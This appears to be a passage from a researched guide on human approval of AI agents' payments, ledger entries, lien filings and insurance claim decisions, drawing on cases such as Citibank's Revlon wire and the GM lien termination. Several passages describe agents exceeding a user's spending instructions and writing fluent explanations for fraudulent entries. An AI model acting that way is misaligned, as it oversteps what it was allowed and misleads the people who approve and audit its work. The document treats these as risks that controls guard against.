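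If a company gives its agent one login to prepare wires and another to release them, the bank receives two valid approvals and its records show that dual control worked. The company will then probably bear the loss if a fraudster deceives the agent. It has in effect given up the protection of dual control, perhaps without anyone deciding to. The credential for releasing wires should be something the agent cannot use, such as a device that an authorized employee carries.

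### Entries in the ledger

An AI agent's entries in a company's own ledger do not pass through a bank. At public companies, section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify periodic reports and accept responsibility for internal controls, including those over the ledger. Under section 404, management must assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the outside auditor must give its own opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of these controls covers both keeping accurate records and spending money only as management and directors have authorized, so the officers are responsible for an agent's payments as well as its ledger entries.

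The Act leaves management to decide who must approve a journal entry. Most American public companies design their controls around a 2013 framework from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations. The framework calls for separating duties that one person shouldn't combine, or using another control where that is impractical. One accountant usually prepares a manual entry and another reviews it, with larger entries going to someone more senior.

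An approver's seniority alone is a poor safeguard. WorldCom, the telephone company whose collapse helped bring about the Act, inflated its profits through journal entries that its finance executives ordered and their subordinates made. The best approver understands the account, did not ask for the entry and gains nothing from it. Suppose an AI agent proposes to reclassify $60,000 of repair costs as equipment. No money moves, but the year's reported profit rises by nearly $60,000 because the company will now spread the cost over several years. A plant manager whose bonus depends on profit may know the most about the repairs and should supply the facts, but someone else should approve the entry.

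An agent also makes it harder to tell routine entries from manual ones. Accounting software has long posted routine entries automatically, such as a fixed monthly rent, because a person approved the rule behind them. An agent that decides whether a repair counts as equipment is doing something closer to an accountant's work on a manual entry. The company should treat the agent's choice of account or amount as manual, even if no person made the entry.

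The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American public companies, requires them to test journal entries for signs of fraud. The warning signs in its fraud standard include entries to seldom-used accounts, entries by people who don't normally make them, round numbers, and entries at the end of a period with little or no explanation. If an AI agent posts every entry under its own login, an auditor can no longer see which employee is behaving unusually. The agent can also write a fluent explanation for any entry, including a fraudulent one. The ledger should therefore show who asked for each entry, who approved it, and whether the agent was applying a fixed rule or making a judgment.

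In *Why your AP AI will fail an audit*, Chard (2026) predicts that most of the accounts payable agents reaching the market in 2026 will not survive once governance gets more attention. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but a buyer can check a product by asking to see the complete approval history of one entry.

### Consumer payments and the authority to spend

Consumers have stronger protection than companies against unauthorized payments, but they can lose much of it by giving an AI agent their credentials. Regulation E is the main federal rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Goodwin reads it as presuming that a payment is authorized if the consumer gave the agent payment credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The presumption ends when the consumer notifies the bank that the agent no longer has permission.

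The protection still applies if a stranger steals the card. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, a consumer who gives adequate notice typically bears at most $50 of unauthorized charges on a credit card and $500 on a debit card. Card network rules often reduce that amount to zero.

Under Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, a payment counts as authorized if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The regulation also lets cardholders dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. Suppose an agent told to buy red shoes for under $100 buys blue ones for $120. The bank may treat the payment as authorized on either a debit or a credit card, but the credit card gives the shopper another ground for dispute. If the shopper wins, the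 merchant usually loses the money, even though it may have sold exactly what the agent ordered.

The law on wires from consumer accounts is less settled. Courts have traditionally applied Article 4A, but New York's attorney general sued Citibank, arguing that part of an online consumer wire falls under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) calls that statute's requirements more demanding for banks than Article 4A. The appeal was still pending in May 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026). If New York wins, banks could face triple damages and strict deadlines for reimbursing customers, the law firm Adams and Reese warns. Even then, a consumer who gave an AI agent a banking login might gain little, because Regulation E's rule about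 shared credentials would probably apply to the wire too.

In Britain and the EU, customers usually have to prove their identity when making an electronic payment. This check, called strong customer authentication, requires two independent elements, each of which is something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). For online payments, the authentication must also be linked to the specific amount and payee.

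An AI agent can't provide a fingerprint, and Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) notes that the current rules do not explicitly provide for authentication by anything other than a human. As a workaround, the customer could authenticate once and the bank could issue the agent a token that works only for a limited time and purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the required link to an exact amount and payee, because a customer who sends an agent to look for a cheap hotel knows neither in advance. Freshfields also describes a prepaid "AI wallet", which lets an agent spend up to a fixed budget without approval for each payment and limits the customer's losses to the amount in the wallet.

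### Google's payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is designed to produce better evidence of what the customer allowed. It relies on *mandates*, which are signed digital records of what a customer authorized an agent to buy or pay. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported the protocol's launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

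If the shopper is present, the purchase goes through these steps:

1. The shopper asks for running shoes, and the agent confirms what it understood in an *intent mandate*.
2. The agent finds a pair and asks the merchant to prepare a cart. The merchant signs the cart, committing itself to supply those shoes at that price.
3. The agent asks the shopper's digital wallet which payment methods will work.
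4. The shopper sees the final cart and payment method on a trusted screen and approves them, usually with a fingerprint or other check on the phone. The phone's signature completes the *cart mandate*.
5. A separate *payment mandate* tells the card network and the shopper's bank that an AI agent was involved and that the shopper was present. They can approve the payment, refuse it or ask for another check.

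If the user won't be present for the purchase, the signed intent mandate serves as the approval. In AP2's example, a user wants two tickets to a Las Vegas concert as soon as they go on sale, as near the stage as possible, for no more than $1,000. The agent repeats the request in its own words, the user signs it with an expiry time, and the agent buys the tickets later. If a merchant has three kinds of seats within the budget, it can require the user to come back, choose and sign a cart mandate, or it can sell the cheapest tickets that fit. The merchant therefore decides whether an instruction is clear enough, and it will lose sales if it asks too often.

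AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* replaces the intent and cart mandates with pairs of "open" and "closed" mandates, one pair for the checkout and one for the payment. An open mandate sets the limits, and a closed mandate records one exact purchase. When the user is absent, the agent signs the closed mandate, and the merchant and the wallet provider check it against the limits the user signed. Ordinary software must do this checking because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. For the same reason, no language model may control the screen on which the user gives approval.

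Software can check whether two tickets cost less than $1,000, but it can't check whether they are "as close as possible" to the stage unless someone turns that wish into a list of acceptable seats. Approval in advance works best for purchases that can be described by a few limits software can check, especially if the buyer can return them. It works poorly for Goodwin's flight with the one-hour connection, because the traveler never thought to set a minimum connection time. Approving each purchase would give the traveler a chance to notice the short connection, but the traveler would have to be available and pay attention.

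It would also give the traveler a weaker case afterwards. In AP2's example, an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart anyway, so the signed cart is evidence against the user. If the agent had bought the blue shoes without asking, under an intent mandate for red shoes, comparing the mandate with the cart would show that the agent was at fault. AP2 offers this only as guidance on evidence, and each payment network sets its own rules on who pays.

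### When an agent exceeds its instructions

According to Goodwin, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user set and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules can protect a company from Visa's fines, but the user can still sue the company for exceeding the authority it was given. Visa and Mastercard are also developing credentials that let merchants distinguish recognized agents from unknown bots, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. These credentials help a merchant establish which agent is buying, but a record of the user's instructions is still needed to show that the agent was allowed to make a particular purchase.

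The law is unsettled on who must repay a user when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. In PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), an enforcement attorney from New York argues that the AI provider should bear the loss. There is a good case for this, because the provider can correct the software, while a bank may see only what the agent spent and not what the customer authorized. But customers give vague instructions and sometimes regret purchases that followed them. Goodwin expects some of these customers to present their regret as a complaint about authorization or delivery, and the merchant may have to pay.

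British regulators might draw on their rules for bank transfers that fraudsters trick customers into making. In most of these cases, the customer's bank must reimburse the customer up to £85,000 and then split the cost equally with the bank that received the money. Freshfields raises this as a possible model for fraud involving AI agents and suggests that banks negotiate contracts to share losses with the agents' developers. If regulators applied the model to an agent's own mistakes, customers would be compensated quickly, but without such contracts the two banks would bear the cost even if neither helped build the agent.

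A signed spending limit makes some of these disputes easier to settle. If a user set a maximum of $100 and the agent spent $120, the provider has little excuse. The same is true of a merchant or wallet provider that had to check the limit and failed to.

### Three approvals for an $894 million mistake

On August 11, 2020, Citibank accidentally sent almost $900 million of its own money to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, after three people had reviewed the transaction. No AI agent was involved, but the case shows that several approvers can all miss the same error.

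Citibank handled payments on a $1.8 billion loan that Revlon took out in 2016. Some lenders were exchanging their share for a different loan, and Revlon had agreed to pay all the lenders the interest that had built up, about $7.8 million. Nobody meant to repay the principal, most of which wasn't due until 2023. Citibank's software, Flexcube, had no simple way to make this payment. Staff had to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then direct the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank.

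Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure, in which one person enters a payment, a second checks it and a third gives final approval. To keep the principal inside the bank, the first employee had to enter the wash account's number in three fields, FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL. Furman (2021), the trial judge in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, found that this employee filled in only PRINCIPAL and that all three wrongly believed this was enough. Citibank's manual had the correct instructions. The checker emailed the senior manager that the principal was going to the wash account, and the manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

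The software then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank and asked whether to continue. It didn't give the amount. The checker, expecting the interest to go out, clicked "YES", and Citibank sent the lenders $893,944,008.52 in principal along with the interest.

The checker and the manager misunderstood the software in the same way as the first employee, so a fourth approver with the same training would probably have accepted the payment too. A third approver is valuable when each person makes mistakes independently. If the checker and the manager had each had an independent, even chance of catching an error, both would have missed only one in four. The manager also relied on an email describing what the payment would do, which is much like trusting an AI agent's summary of its own work. A screen showing that the bank was going to send out about $902 million would have been far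 more useful than another approver.

The checker had missed the error on the payment screen, but he found it the next morning during his routine comparison of the previous day's credits and debits, which showed what had actually moved. By 9:37 a.m. he had reported that the principal appeared to have gone out. In a similar case at Citibank in April 2024, an employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A second employee missed the error before processing, but a third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught it 90 minutes after posting, according to Fortune (2025). The bank reversed the transfer within hours, since the money had never left it. Citi had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in a single year, according to an internal report cited by ThinkAdvisor (2025).

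Recovering the Revlon money was much harder. Citibank began asking for it back the next afternoon, and managers representing about 200 lenders returned some $385 million. Ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank sued. New York law generally requires people to return money they receive by mistake. But a creditor can keep a mistaken payment of a valid debt if the creditor did nothing to cause the mistake and had no notice of it. Furman applied this exception and let the lenders keep the money. They had received exactly what Revlon owed them, and he found it reasonable for them to believe that Revlon had repaid the loan early.

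The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP* (2022). Revlon was in deep financial trouble, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the court held that the lenders had enough warning of a mistake. It also held that the exception didn't apply because the debt wasn't due for another three years. According to Justia's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, the case went back to the trial court in October 2022, more than two years after the payment.

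Seward & Kissel's *Down to the Wire* describes the ruling as narrowing the exception to a very specific set of facts. But those facts are common in accounts payable, where most of the money goes to suppliers with genuine bills that are due. If an AI agent pays the packaging supplier's $8,400 invoice on its due date, when the treasurer had meant to hold the cash another week, the company should not expect the supplier to return the money.

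## Who should approve the filing or release of a lien?

For a lien on business property, the law generally gives the borrower authority over the first filing and the creditor authority over its release.

### What a financing statement does

Suppose a bank lends the packaging supplier $500,000 with the supplier's machines as security. They sign a security agreement that creates the lien. Other lenders can't see that agreement, so the bank files a financing statement (form UCC-1) with a state office, naming the debtor, the creditor and the property. Filing protects the lien against the supplier's other creditors. Lawyers call this *perfecting* the lien.

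Lenders with liens on the same property generally rank in the order they filed or perfected. Suppose a second bank lends $300,000 against the same machines and files a month later. If the supplier fails and the machines sell for $600,000, the first bank gets its $500,000 and the second gets $100,000. If the first bank has terminated its filing by mistake, the second bank collects its full $300,000 first. In a bankruptcy, the first bank could lose the remaining $300,000 too, because a trustee can set aside an unperfected lien. The bank would then share with unsecured creditors.

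Mistakes in an initial filing mostly hurt the creditor that makes them. Under the Delaware Code, a filing with the wrong debtor name has no effect unless a search under the correct name would still find it. An AI agent can run that search once the filing office accepts the filing. If the search misses the filing, the creditor can file again, but its priority among creditors dates from the corrected filing.

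Amendments also carry timing risks. An amendment that adds property protects the creditor's claim to that property only from the day of the amendment. A continuation, which extends a filing beyond its usual five years, must arrive in the last six months of that period. If a filing expires on March 1, 2027, a continuation won't count if an agent submits it in August 2026 or if an approver doesn't accept it until March 2, 2027.

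A termination statement (form UCC-3) is the most dangerous filing for a creditor. It identifies the original filing by file number, so a wrong number can immediately end protection for a different loan.

### Whose authority each filing needs

Under section 9-509 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the debtor must authorize the initial filing and any amendment that adds property or another debtor. By signing the security agreement, the debtor automatically authorizes a filing that covers the property the agreement describes. The official comments, reproduced in the D.C. Code's *Persons entitled to file a record*, give the example of a creditor who files against inventory and accounts when the agreement covers only inventory. The debtor has authorized the filing against inventory but not against accounts. An AI agent that broadened the description to be safe would make the same mistake.

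The creditor named in the public filing, called the *secured party of record*, must authorize a termination. The main exception applies to borrowers who have repaid. Once a business borrower owes nothing and the creditor has no commitment to lend more, the borrower can send a signed demand for a termination. Section 9-513 then gives the creditor 20 days to file one or send one to the borrower. If the creditor does neither, the borrower can authorize the termination, which must indicate that the borrower authorized it. For consumer goods, the creditor must file within a month after the debt ends, even without a demand.

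Section 9-510 makes a filing effective only to the extent that the person who filed it was entitled to do so, but the filing office doesn't investigate this. According to the comments, a court decides whether a filing was authorized, and it doesn't matter who physically submits the record. An AI agent can therefore file a valid termination if the creditor authorized the filing. But the office may also accept an unauthorized termination, and a later lender reading the public record would see no difference.

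Anyone who files a financing statement without the debtor's authorization is liable for actual damages and, under the uniform text, a further $500. A creditor that ignores a valid demand for a termination faces the same liability. Deliberately false filings can also be crimes. Filing a public record with intent to deceive is a felony in New York, according to ProPublica. Under federal law, filing a false lien against a federal official in retaliation for official work carries up to ten years in prison.

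### How General Motors' lenders released the wrong lien

The Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co.* (2015) arose from two unrelated General Motors debts on which JPMorgan Chase represented the lenders. One was a synthetic lease, a property financing of about $300 million from 2001, and the other was a $1.5 billion loan from 2006. JPMorgan had 28 financing statements filed for the 2006 loan, and the most important one covered equipment and fixtures at 42 GM facilities.

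In September 2008, GM told its law firm, Mayer Brown, that it planned to repay the synthetic lease. A partner gave the paperwork to an associate, who asked a paralegal to search Delaware's records for filings against GM. The paralegal wasn't familiar with the deal and didn't know why the associate wanted the search. The search returned three filings. Two belonged to the synthetic lease, and the third was the main filing for the $1.5 billion loan. Mayer Brown put all three on its closing checklist and drafted a termination for each.

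Mayer Brown sent the drafts to the JPMorgan managing director who was supervising the payoff and had signed the documents for the larger loan, and to JPMorgan's lawyers at Simpson Thacher & Bartlett. A Simpson Thacher lawyer replied, "Nice job on the documents," and asked only for a change in how they described JPMorgan. The same lawyer then approved an escrow agreement that listed the three terminations by file number. GM repaid the synthetic lease on October 30, 2008, and Mayer Brown filed all three terminations.

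Lenders who later sued Mayer Brown alleged that a second paralegal had spotted the extra filing in time and warned the associate, who ignored the warning. They also alleged that the first paralegal had reused an old search to save money. In *Oakland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Mayer Brown, LLP* (2017), the Seventh Circuit accepted these allegations only to decide whether the suit could proceed.

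The mistake came to light after GM filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. JPMorgan argued that the termination was unauthorized because it had agreed to release only the liens for the synthetic lease. The bankruptcy court accepted this argument. On appeal, the Second Circuit asked the Delaware Supreme Court whether a creditor must intend to end the particular lien listed on the form, or need only knowingly approve the form for filing.

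In 2014, the Delaware court answered that a creditor only has to approve the form, not understand what filing it will do, according to Justia's *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors of Motors Liquidation Co. v. JP Morgan*. Ortiz explains in *Second Circuit Holds Secured Creditor to Errant Termination Statement Filing* that the court wanted people to be able to rely on public filings as written. It also thought that creditors would have little reason to check their filings if they could escape the consequences of mistakes. The Second Circuit then found that JPMorgan had approved the form, both through its own review and through its lawyers' replies, and concluded that "nothing more is needed."

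Foley & Lardner's *Lender Beware* points out that the Second Circuit never discussed the law of mistake, which the Uniform Commercial Code generally preserves. The firm suggests that a creditor elsewhere could raise it, especially if both sides made the same mistake and no later buyer or lender relied on the termination. The criticism is fair, since the ruling benefited GM's unsecured creditors rather than a lender that had searched the records and found the equipment free of liens. But a creditor can't count on this argument, because it can't control who relies on the public record before it discovers the error.

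The lenders had received full repayment in July 2009, and GM's other creditors sued to recover the money. The case settled in May 2019 for $231 million (Hals, 2019, *Long fight over error in JPMorgan loan to GM settles*), about 15 percent of the loan. The mistaken termination had not affected the other 27 filings, so the lenders never lost all of their security.

The Seventh Circuit rejected the lenders' suit against Mayer Brown, holding that the firm owed a duty to its client, GM, and not to the lenders on the other side of the deal. A creditor therefore shouldn't count on a borrower's lawyers to protect it from a mistake in a release, and it has even less reason to count on a borrower's AI agent.

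### What the approver needs to see

A person who accepts an AI agent's termination statement is in the same position as JPMorgan. If the creditor has authorized that person to release liens, accepting the statement makes the filing effective, even if the person thought it concerned another loan.

A careless review can leave the creditor worse off than no review. If JPMorgan had told GM to release the liens for the synthetic lease and had never received the forms, JPMorgan could have argued more convincingly that Mayer Brown exceeded its instructions. It is still risky for a creditor to let its own agent file without review, because a court may well treat whatever that agent files as the creditor's own act.

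The approver should be someone the creditor has authorized to release that loan. That person needs to see the file number, the loan that the filing secures, and the amount and arrival date of the payoff that justifies the release. For the GM closing, the essential information would have fit in a small table.

| File number | Debt the filing secured | Was GM repaying it? |
|---|---|---|
| 2092532 5 | 2001 synthetic lease, about $300 million | Yes |
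| 2092526 7 | 2001 synthetic lease, about $300 million | Yes |
| 6416808 4 | 2006 term loan, about $1.5 billion | No |

The managing director had signed the documents for the larger loan and would probably have recognized it in the third row, but the drafts identified it by a file number that few people would recognize.

Foley & Lardner advises lenders to match the file numbers on terminations with those on the original financing statements. This check works only if the list of originals comes from a reliable source. At the GM closing, the numbers on the checklist matched those on the terminations because both came from the same search. The creditor should compare the numbers on the terminations with the list of filings it made for the loan being repaid. Ordinary software can do this and block any termination whose number isn't on the list. The approver should then accept each termination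 separately, not as part of a package of closing documents.

The 20-day period normally leaves enough time for this, but a borrower who is refinancing will want the release on the day of closing. The approver can prepare by checking the file numbers in advance, and then only has to confirm that the money has arrived.

A search of the public record soon after the closing can catch an error the approver missed. Citibank caught its Revlon error with a similar check, comparing credits and debits the morning after the payment. The Utah Code's *Termination statement* requires the filing office to notify the creditor within 14 days of a termination. In other states, an AI agent could run the search and report any filing that has ended unexpectedly. If JPMorgan had learned of its mistake in November 2008, it could have filed again about seven months before the bankruptcy. It would probably have kept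 most of its protection, since a trustee can generally undo only protection that an ordinary creditor gained in the 90 days before bankruptcy.

Initial filings need less checking beforehand. The debtor has already authorized them by signing the security agreement, and a day's delay can put the lender behind another creditor. A lender can reasonably let an agent file at once, using the agreement's description of the property, and have an employee check the debtor's name and the description later that day.

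### What filing tools leave to a person

The AI products now on sale mainly prepare filings. In April, Wolters Kluwer introduced an assistant that reads loan agreements, fills in the UCC-1, flags missing or ambiguous details and recommends where to file. The user reviews, adjusts and approves the form before submitting it, according to *iLien Filing Assistant powered by Expert AI* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Martinez (2026) reported in *Equipment lenders turn to AI as originations, data volumes rise* that lenders can also transfer data from their loan systems into Wolters Kluwer's software with little human intervention.

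Wolters Kluwer describes the person's new role as "quality-control reviewer". That suits an initial filing, where the main task is to confirm that the form matches a document the debtor has signed. It isn't enough for a termination, because a clerk may be able to confirm that every box is correct without having authority to release the lien or knowing whether the borrower has paid.

Bulk filing adds to the risk. Wolters Kluwer's *UCC Hub* lets teams create, update and submit many filings at once, and it also manages terminations. A lender that sends terminations in bulk could release dozens of liens with one approval, so it needs to match each lien to a payoff first.

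Other vendors also leave the final decision to the user. Kolena's software flags discrepancies in filings and cites the source documents, but the lender's team makes the legal and credit judgment, according to Kolena's *How Private Lenders Are Using AI to Cut UCC Filing Review Labor*. CaseMark drafts financing statements and continuations and tells users to confirm the requirements with the filing office.

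### Mechanics' liens and waivers

A mechanics' lien gives an unpaid contractor, subcontractor or supplier a claim on the building it worked on. Hospitals can have a comparable claim on a patient's settlement money. Mechanics' liens have short deadlines, so a slow approval can do as much damage as a wrong one.

Under the California Civil Code, a contractor hired directly by the owner must record its lien within 90 days of completing the work or 60 days after the owner records a notice of completion, whichever comes first. *Civil Code section 8414* shortens the 60 days to 30 for subcontractors and suppliers. The claimant then has 90 days to sue, according to Husch Blackwell's *California*.

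Suppose an owner records a notice of completion on June 1 while a subcontractor is still owed $40,000. The subcontractor's AI agent drafts a lien claim on June 28, but the approver is on vacation until July 6, and the filing deadline passes before then. The subcontractor can still sue the contractor that hired it, but it has lost its claim on the building, which matters most if that contractor is insolvent. The agent should have asked for approval as soon as the owner recorded the notice, and the subcontractor should have named a second approver.

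California requires the claimant to sign a lien claim and verify that it is true, so the company can't let the agent file alone. The approver should be someone who knows what work the company did and how much of the bill remains unpaid.

Contractors also sign lien waivers, usually because an owner or lender wants one before or at the time of payment. California has separate forms for payments that have arrived and those that haven't. The conditional form in *Civil Code section 8136* takes effect only when the claimant receives the final payment. The unconditional form is enforceable once the claimant signs it, "even if you have not been paid", according to the notice reproduced by FindLaw. The claimant then gives up the lien, along with rights against a payment bond and against construction money that the owner or lender still holds.

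An AI agent could easily pick the wrong form if a customer emails asking for "the final waiver". A company can let an agent prepare conditional waivers with a light check of the amount and the project. An unconditional waiver should be approved by someone who has seen the money in the company's bank account, because a customer's assurance that a check is in the mail doesn't show that the company has been paid.

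In Georgia, a lien waiver tied to a future payment can become final even if the payment is never made. It takes effect 90 days after the claimant signs it unless the claimant has filed an affidavit of nonpayment in the county where the property is located, according to the statute on FindLaw. The company should therefore assign someone to confirm payment well before the 90 days end.

Georgia's law on lien waivers used to be harsher. In 2019, the Georgia Court of Appeals considered waivers for $8,260.53 and $4,916.76 signed by a company that was not paid and missed the 60-day deadline to object. The court held that the waivers bound the company "for all purposes", as Levelset's *Georgia Lien Waivers* explains, so it had given up its right to collect the debt as well as the lien. In 2020, the state limited the effect of these waivers to lien and bond rights and extended the deadline to 90 days.

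### Robo-signing

During the American foreclosure crisis that began in 2007, banks and other mortgage servicers had employees sign thousands of legal documents they hadn't read. Many were sworn statements of fact (affidavits) about what a homeowner owed and who had the right to foreclose. The practice became known as robo-signing when it came to light in 2010.

Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a document-signing team at the mortgage servicer GMAC, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. He also acknowledged signing 400 a day, which would leave about 72 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* collects similar testimony from employees of other companies. A Chase employee claimed only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". An employee of OneWest Bank spent "not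 more than 30 seconds" on each document and relied on a contractor to check the facts.

The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS examined about 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) found that signers often hadn't personally checked the documents or didn't know enough about the facts they swore to. The regulators took enforcement action against all 14 servicers. In 2012, five of the largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other mortgage abuses.

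Most of the unread documents may have been right about the main point, since the borrowers in the regulators' sample were seriously behind on their loans and the servicers generally had the papers they needed to foreclose. But examiners found some foreclosures that should have stopped because the borrower had legal protection as a member of the military, had just filed for bankruptcy or was making payments under a trial loan modification. The sample was too small to show how many there were. Signers could have caught these cases only by reading the files. When most documents are correct, a company can go a long time without noticing that nobody is reading them.

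GMAC defended some of Stephan's signatures by distinguishing affidavits from assignments, which transfer a mortgage from one company to another. It argued that the signer of an assignment needs authority but no knowledge of the facts. The Delaware court reasoned similarly about terminations. But in 2010 Stephan also signed an assignment on behalf of Ameriquest, a lender that had gone out of business in 2007, and GMAC acknowledged that he had no authority to do so. Checking the signer's authority would have stopped that document even if nobody had read the rest of it.

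An affidavit requires more, because the signer swears that the facts are true. An employee can't meet that requirement by trusting the AI agent that drafted the affidavit, just as the OneWest employee couldn't meet it by trusting a contractor. After the scandal, GMAC had its signers check affidavits against its computerized records and considered this sufficient. Thomas Cox, a lawyer who had questioned Stephan under oath, objected that the signers still weren't looking at the original documents. Checking the database can catch a miscopied figure, but not a payment that the servicer never recorded. If an agent drafts an affidavit from the same database, the signer needs to look at the underlying loan documents and payment records, and a company that expects 400 signatures a day hasn't allowed time for that.

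## Must a person decide an insurance claim?

American law generally lets software pay an insurance claim, but a growing number of states require a person to make certain denial decisions. Most of these laws cover health insurance, where the person usually has to be a doctor or another licensed clinician.

### From notice to payment or denial

An AI agent could handle every stage of a claim and would write to a record at each one. Suppose a storm damages a roof and the homeowner claims $9,000, the amount of a roofer's estimate.

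| Stage | What the agent writes | What a mistake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A claim file with the date and cause of the damage | A wrong date can put the storm outside the policy period |
| Coverage check | A finding that the policy does or doesn't cover the damage | The insurer refuses a valid claim or pays an invalid one |
| Valuation | An estimate of the loss | The homeowner gets too little or too much |
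| Reserve | An entry in the insurer's accounts for what it expects to pay | The accounts misstate what the insurer owes |
| Payment | An instruction to the bank | The insurer may not get the money back |
| Denial | A letter to the homeowner and a closed file | The homeowner goes without the money and may miss the deadline to dispute the decision |

Only a payment or a denial takes effect outside the insurer, but an earlier entry often decides the outcome. Suppose the agent misjudges the roof's shingles as older than they are from photographs and values the damage at $6,500. The insurer pays that amount promptly without sending a denial letter, and the homeowner is $2,500 short. An approval step that applies only to denials would miss this underpayment, as well as a file that the agent closes because the homeowner overlooked a request for documents. An insurer can catch both by having ordinary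 software compare each outcome with the amount claimed and send any unexplained shortfall to an adjuster, the person who investigates and values claims.

The homeowner never sees the reserve, so an error there mostly affects the insurer and those who rely on its accounts. If an agent sets reserves 10 percent too low on 5,000 claims of $9,000 each, the accounts understate what the insurer owes by $4.5 million. An actuary or senior claims manager should approve the agent's method and check the totals. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which American state regulators coordinate, has drafted a questionnaire in which insurers would count the AI models that directly affect consumers separately from those with a material financial effect (NAIC, 2026).

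Insurers already use AI for parts of this work. The Florida House of Representatives' staff analysis *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) cites surveys in which 88 percent of auto insurers and 70 percent of home insurers used AI or planned to. In claims, they used it to analyze accident photographs, estimate settlement values and detect fraud. Agents that act on their own are rarer. According to the NAIC, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, told regulators in August 2026 that agentic AI was still mostly in early pilots.

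### Why denials get more protection than payments

An insurer that wrongly denies a claim keeps the money, so the error may never be noticed unless the claimant disputes it, and the claimant may not know what the policy covers.

Wrongful payments harm policyholders as well as insurers. Suppose an insurer pays 10,000 roof claims a year at $9,000 each, and 2 percent of them are fraudulent or not covered. If it passes the whole $1.8 million loss on to its 200,000 customers, each pays another $9. Wrongly denying the same number of claims also costs $1.8 million, but 200 families lose $9,000 each. Customers can absorb a $9 increase far more easily than a $9,000 loss, which is a good reason for the law to concentrate on wrongful denials.

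Slow reviews can also hurt people with valid claims. If a hurricane produces 20,000 claims and each review takes an hour, 50 adjusters working 40 hours a week need ten weeks to finish. But requiring review only for denials and reductions doesn't delay any claim that the AI would pay in full. Some valid claims will wait because the AI wrongly recommended denying them, but without review they would have been denied.

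The different treatment gives insurers a reason to pay claims they doubt. If a proper review costs $60, paying a suspicious $50 claim is cheaper than refusing it, and a fraudster who learns this can submit hundreds. The law can leave that problem to insurers because they bear the loss first. An insurer that lets an agent pay claims should set a maximum amount, keep running totals for each claimant and repairer, and have adjusters check a sample of payments.

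### Florida's House Bill 527

Florida's HB 527 would have required a person to make every decision to deny or reduce a claim. It covered workers' compensation carriers, health maintenance organizations and other insurers, so it applied to property and car claims as well as medical ones. AI could still process claims and recommend an outcome, and the bill didn't require a person to review claims paid in full.

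The version that passed the House, the Florida House of Representatives' *An act relating to mandatory human reviews of insurance claim denials* (2026), gave the decision to a "qualified human professional". This meant an individual with authority under the state's insurance code to adjust or deny that particular claim. If AI had assisted, the professional had to do three things before denying or reducing payment:

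1. Analyze the facts and the policy terms independently of the AI.
2. Review the accuracy of the AI's output.
3. Determine that some or all of the claim was not payable, or that the insurer should pay less.

The insurer had to record who made the decision, when, and on what basis, including any information from the AI. Its denial letter had to give an identifier and contact details for the decision maker, and state that AI was not the only basis for the decision. Its claims manual had to explain how it used AI and how it complied with the law.

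Independent analysis is the most demanding of these requirements. Adjusters who read only the AI's summary haven't met it, because they won't know if the summary omits a second roofer's report. They have to open the photographs and the policy, which uses up much of the time AI saves on these claims. The recorded times would help regulators enforce the rule. If they showed that one adjuster had denied 50 claims in the same minute, a regulator could ask how the adjuster had analyzed them.

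The bill didn't define what counted as reducing a claim. The meaning is fairly clear when a health insurer pays less than a doctor billed, but a home insurer might argue that its own $6,500 valuation didn't reduce anything. The bill also didn't cover delay, so an agent could have kept requesting documents without anyone's approval. Florida's separate deadline for property insurers, generally 60 days to pay or deny a claim, would have limited the delay but wouldn't have required a person to approve the requests.

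The original version was stricter. According to Florida House of Representatives staff, it also covered simple algorithms, had professionals review one another's decisions, and required denial letters to identify the decision maker.

Hillary Cassel, the bill's sponsor and a lawyer for policyholders, argued that nobody should lose a claim "based solely on an automated output". Hospital and medical associations supported the bill (Saunders, *Florida House panel approves insurance AI restriction proposal*, 2025). Their members submit claims, so they had a financial interest in it, as did the insurers who opposed it. Three insurance trade groups objected that the bill could slow claims handling and that existing law already required fairness. One of their representatives, Robert Passmore, added that AI can reduce errors (Insurance Journal, *Florida House Panel Passes Bill Requiring Human Touch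 on Claims Denials*, 2025).

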